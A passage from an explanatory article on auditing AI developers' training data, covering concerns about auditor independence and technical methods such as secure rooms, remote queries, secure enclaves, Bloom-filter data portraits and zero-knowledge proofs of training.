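A person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as valuable property can also be what the public needs to judge a risk. The two may be the same in an audit of training data, where leaving the name of a source out of the report means leaving out the finding.

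Critics object that AI companies choose their own examiners. Anthropic picked Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, so Goodfire's project looks more like contract work than an independent audit. Goodfire reportedly declined the offer.

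Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with employees find it difficult to criticise them. But he also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. It is hard to give auditors that access without making them less willing to criticise. Fixed terms, rotating staff and payment by someone other than the developer would help. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. An outside arbitrator who could read the full text would be a better safeguard than a promise not to suppress bad news.

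Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have still published unwelcome findings. NPR mentions a recent METR report on how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its development of new models, which alarmed other researchers. Such access agreements can produce valuable evidence, but they suit questions the developer is willing to have answered.

### Checking data that stays secret

Some technical arrangements could let an auditor answer a narrow question without taking the data away. The simplest is a secure room like the one where the authors' experts inspected OpenAI's training data. It prevents copying, but an auditor can't easily tell whether the company has given her all the files. METR's researchers needed two further visits to get a more complete dataset.

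In a remote query, an auditor studies a company's data without seeing it. She writes a program and tests it on invented records with the same structure as the real ones. The company inspects the program, runs it on the real data and returns the result. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for remote queries, has let outside researchers study recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. The projects showed that companies will accept such queries on live systems, but didn't involve a chatbot's training data.

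A remote query would also require the forum team to send patients' posts to the developer to search for them. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, can keep both sides' material private. It keeps data encrypted in memory and produces cryptographic evidence of which program is running. The team and the developer would each check the program, send in their data encrypted and receive only the number of matches. OpenMined tried the idea with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, so it tested the procedure without putting anyone's secrets at risk.

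A developer could also publish a searchable fingerprint of its data. In *Data Portraits* (2023), Marone and Van Durme did this for the Pile, the open text collection that contained Books3. They used a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. For each short string of text in the collection, several mathematical functions pick positions in the row and set those bits to one. To check a string, the auditor applies the same functions. If any of the bits is still zero, the string is definitely not in the filter. If all are one, it probably is. The chance of a false match is approximately

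(1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*,

where *n* is the number of strings, *m* the number of bits and *k* the number of functions. With ten bits per string and seven functions, it is about 0.8%. If three separate strings from one post all match, the chance that all three are false matches is about one in two million, assuming the errors are independent.

The filter for the Pile took up about 3% as much space as the text. A filter like this would give the forum team the yes-or-no answer it wants, without a visit or a contract. But it would miss posts that the developer reworded or cleaned differently. Anyone who could guess the wording of a private message could test whether it was in the data. A dishonest developer could also leave the forum out of the filter.

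Zero-knowledge proofs are a possible remedy for dishonesty, because they let a developer show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In ZkAudit, a system that Waiwitlikhit, Kang and colleagues presented in 2024, the developer publishes cryptographic commitments to its dataset and weights. These reveal nothing about the data or weights but prevent the developer from changing them later. The developer then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. When an auditor asks a question, such as whether a work is in the data, the developer publishes the answer with a proof that it computed the answer correctly. The training proof must start from untrained weights, or the developer could hide an earlier round of training on other material.

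Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated this on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. The computation needed rises steeply with the size of the model. Another 2024 system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with ten million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a large language model. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

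Developers could adopt part of the method now by publishing a commitment to the training data before they release a model. An auditor in a secure room could then check that the files she is given match the commitment. If they match, she would know that nobody removed the forum's posts after hearing about her request, but she would still have to trust that the developer committed to the data it really used.
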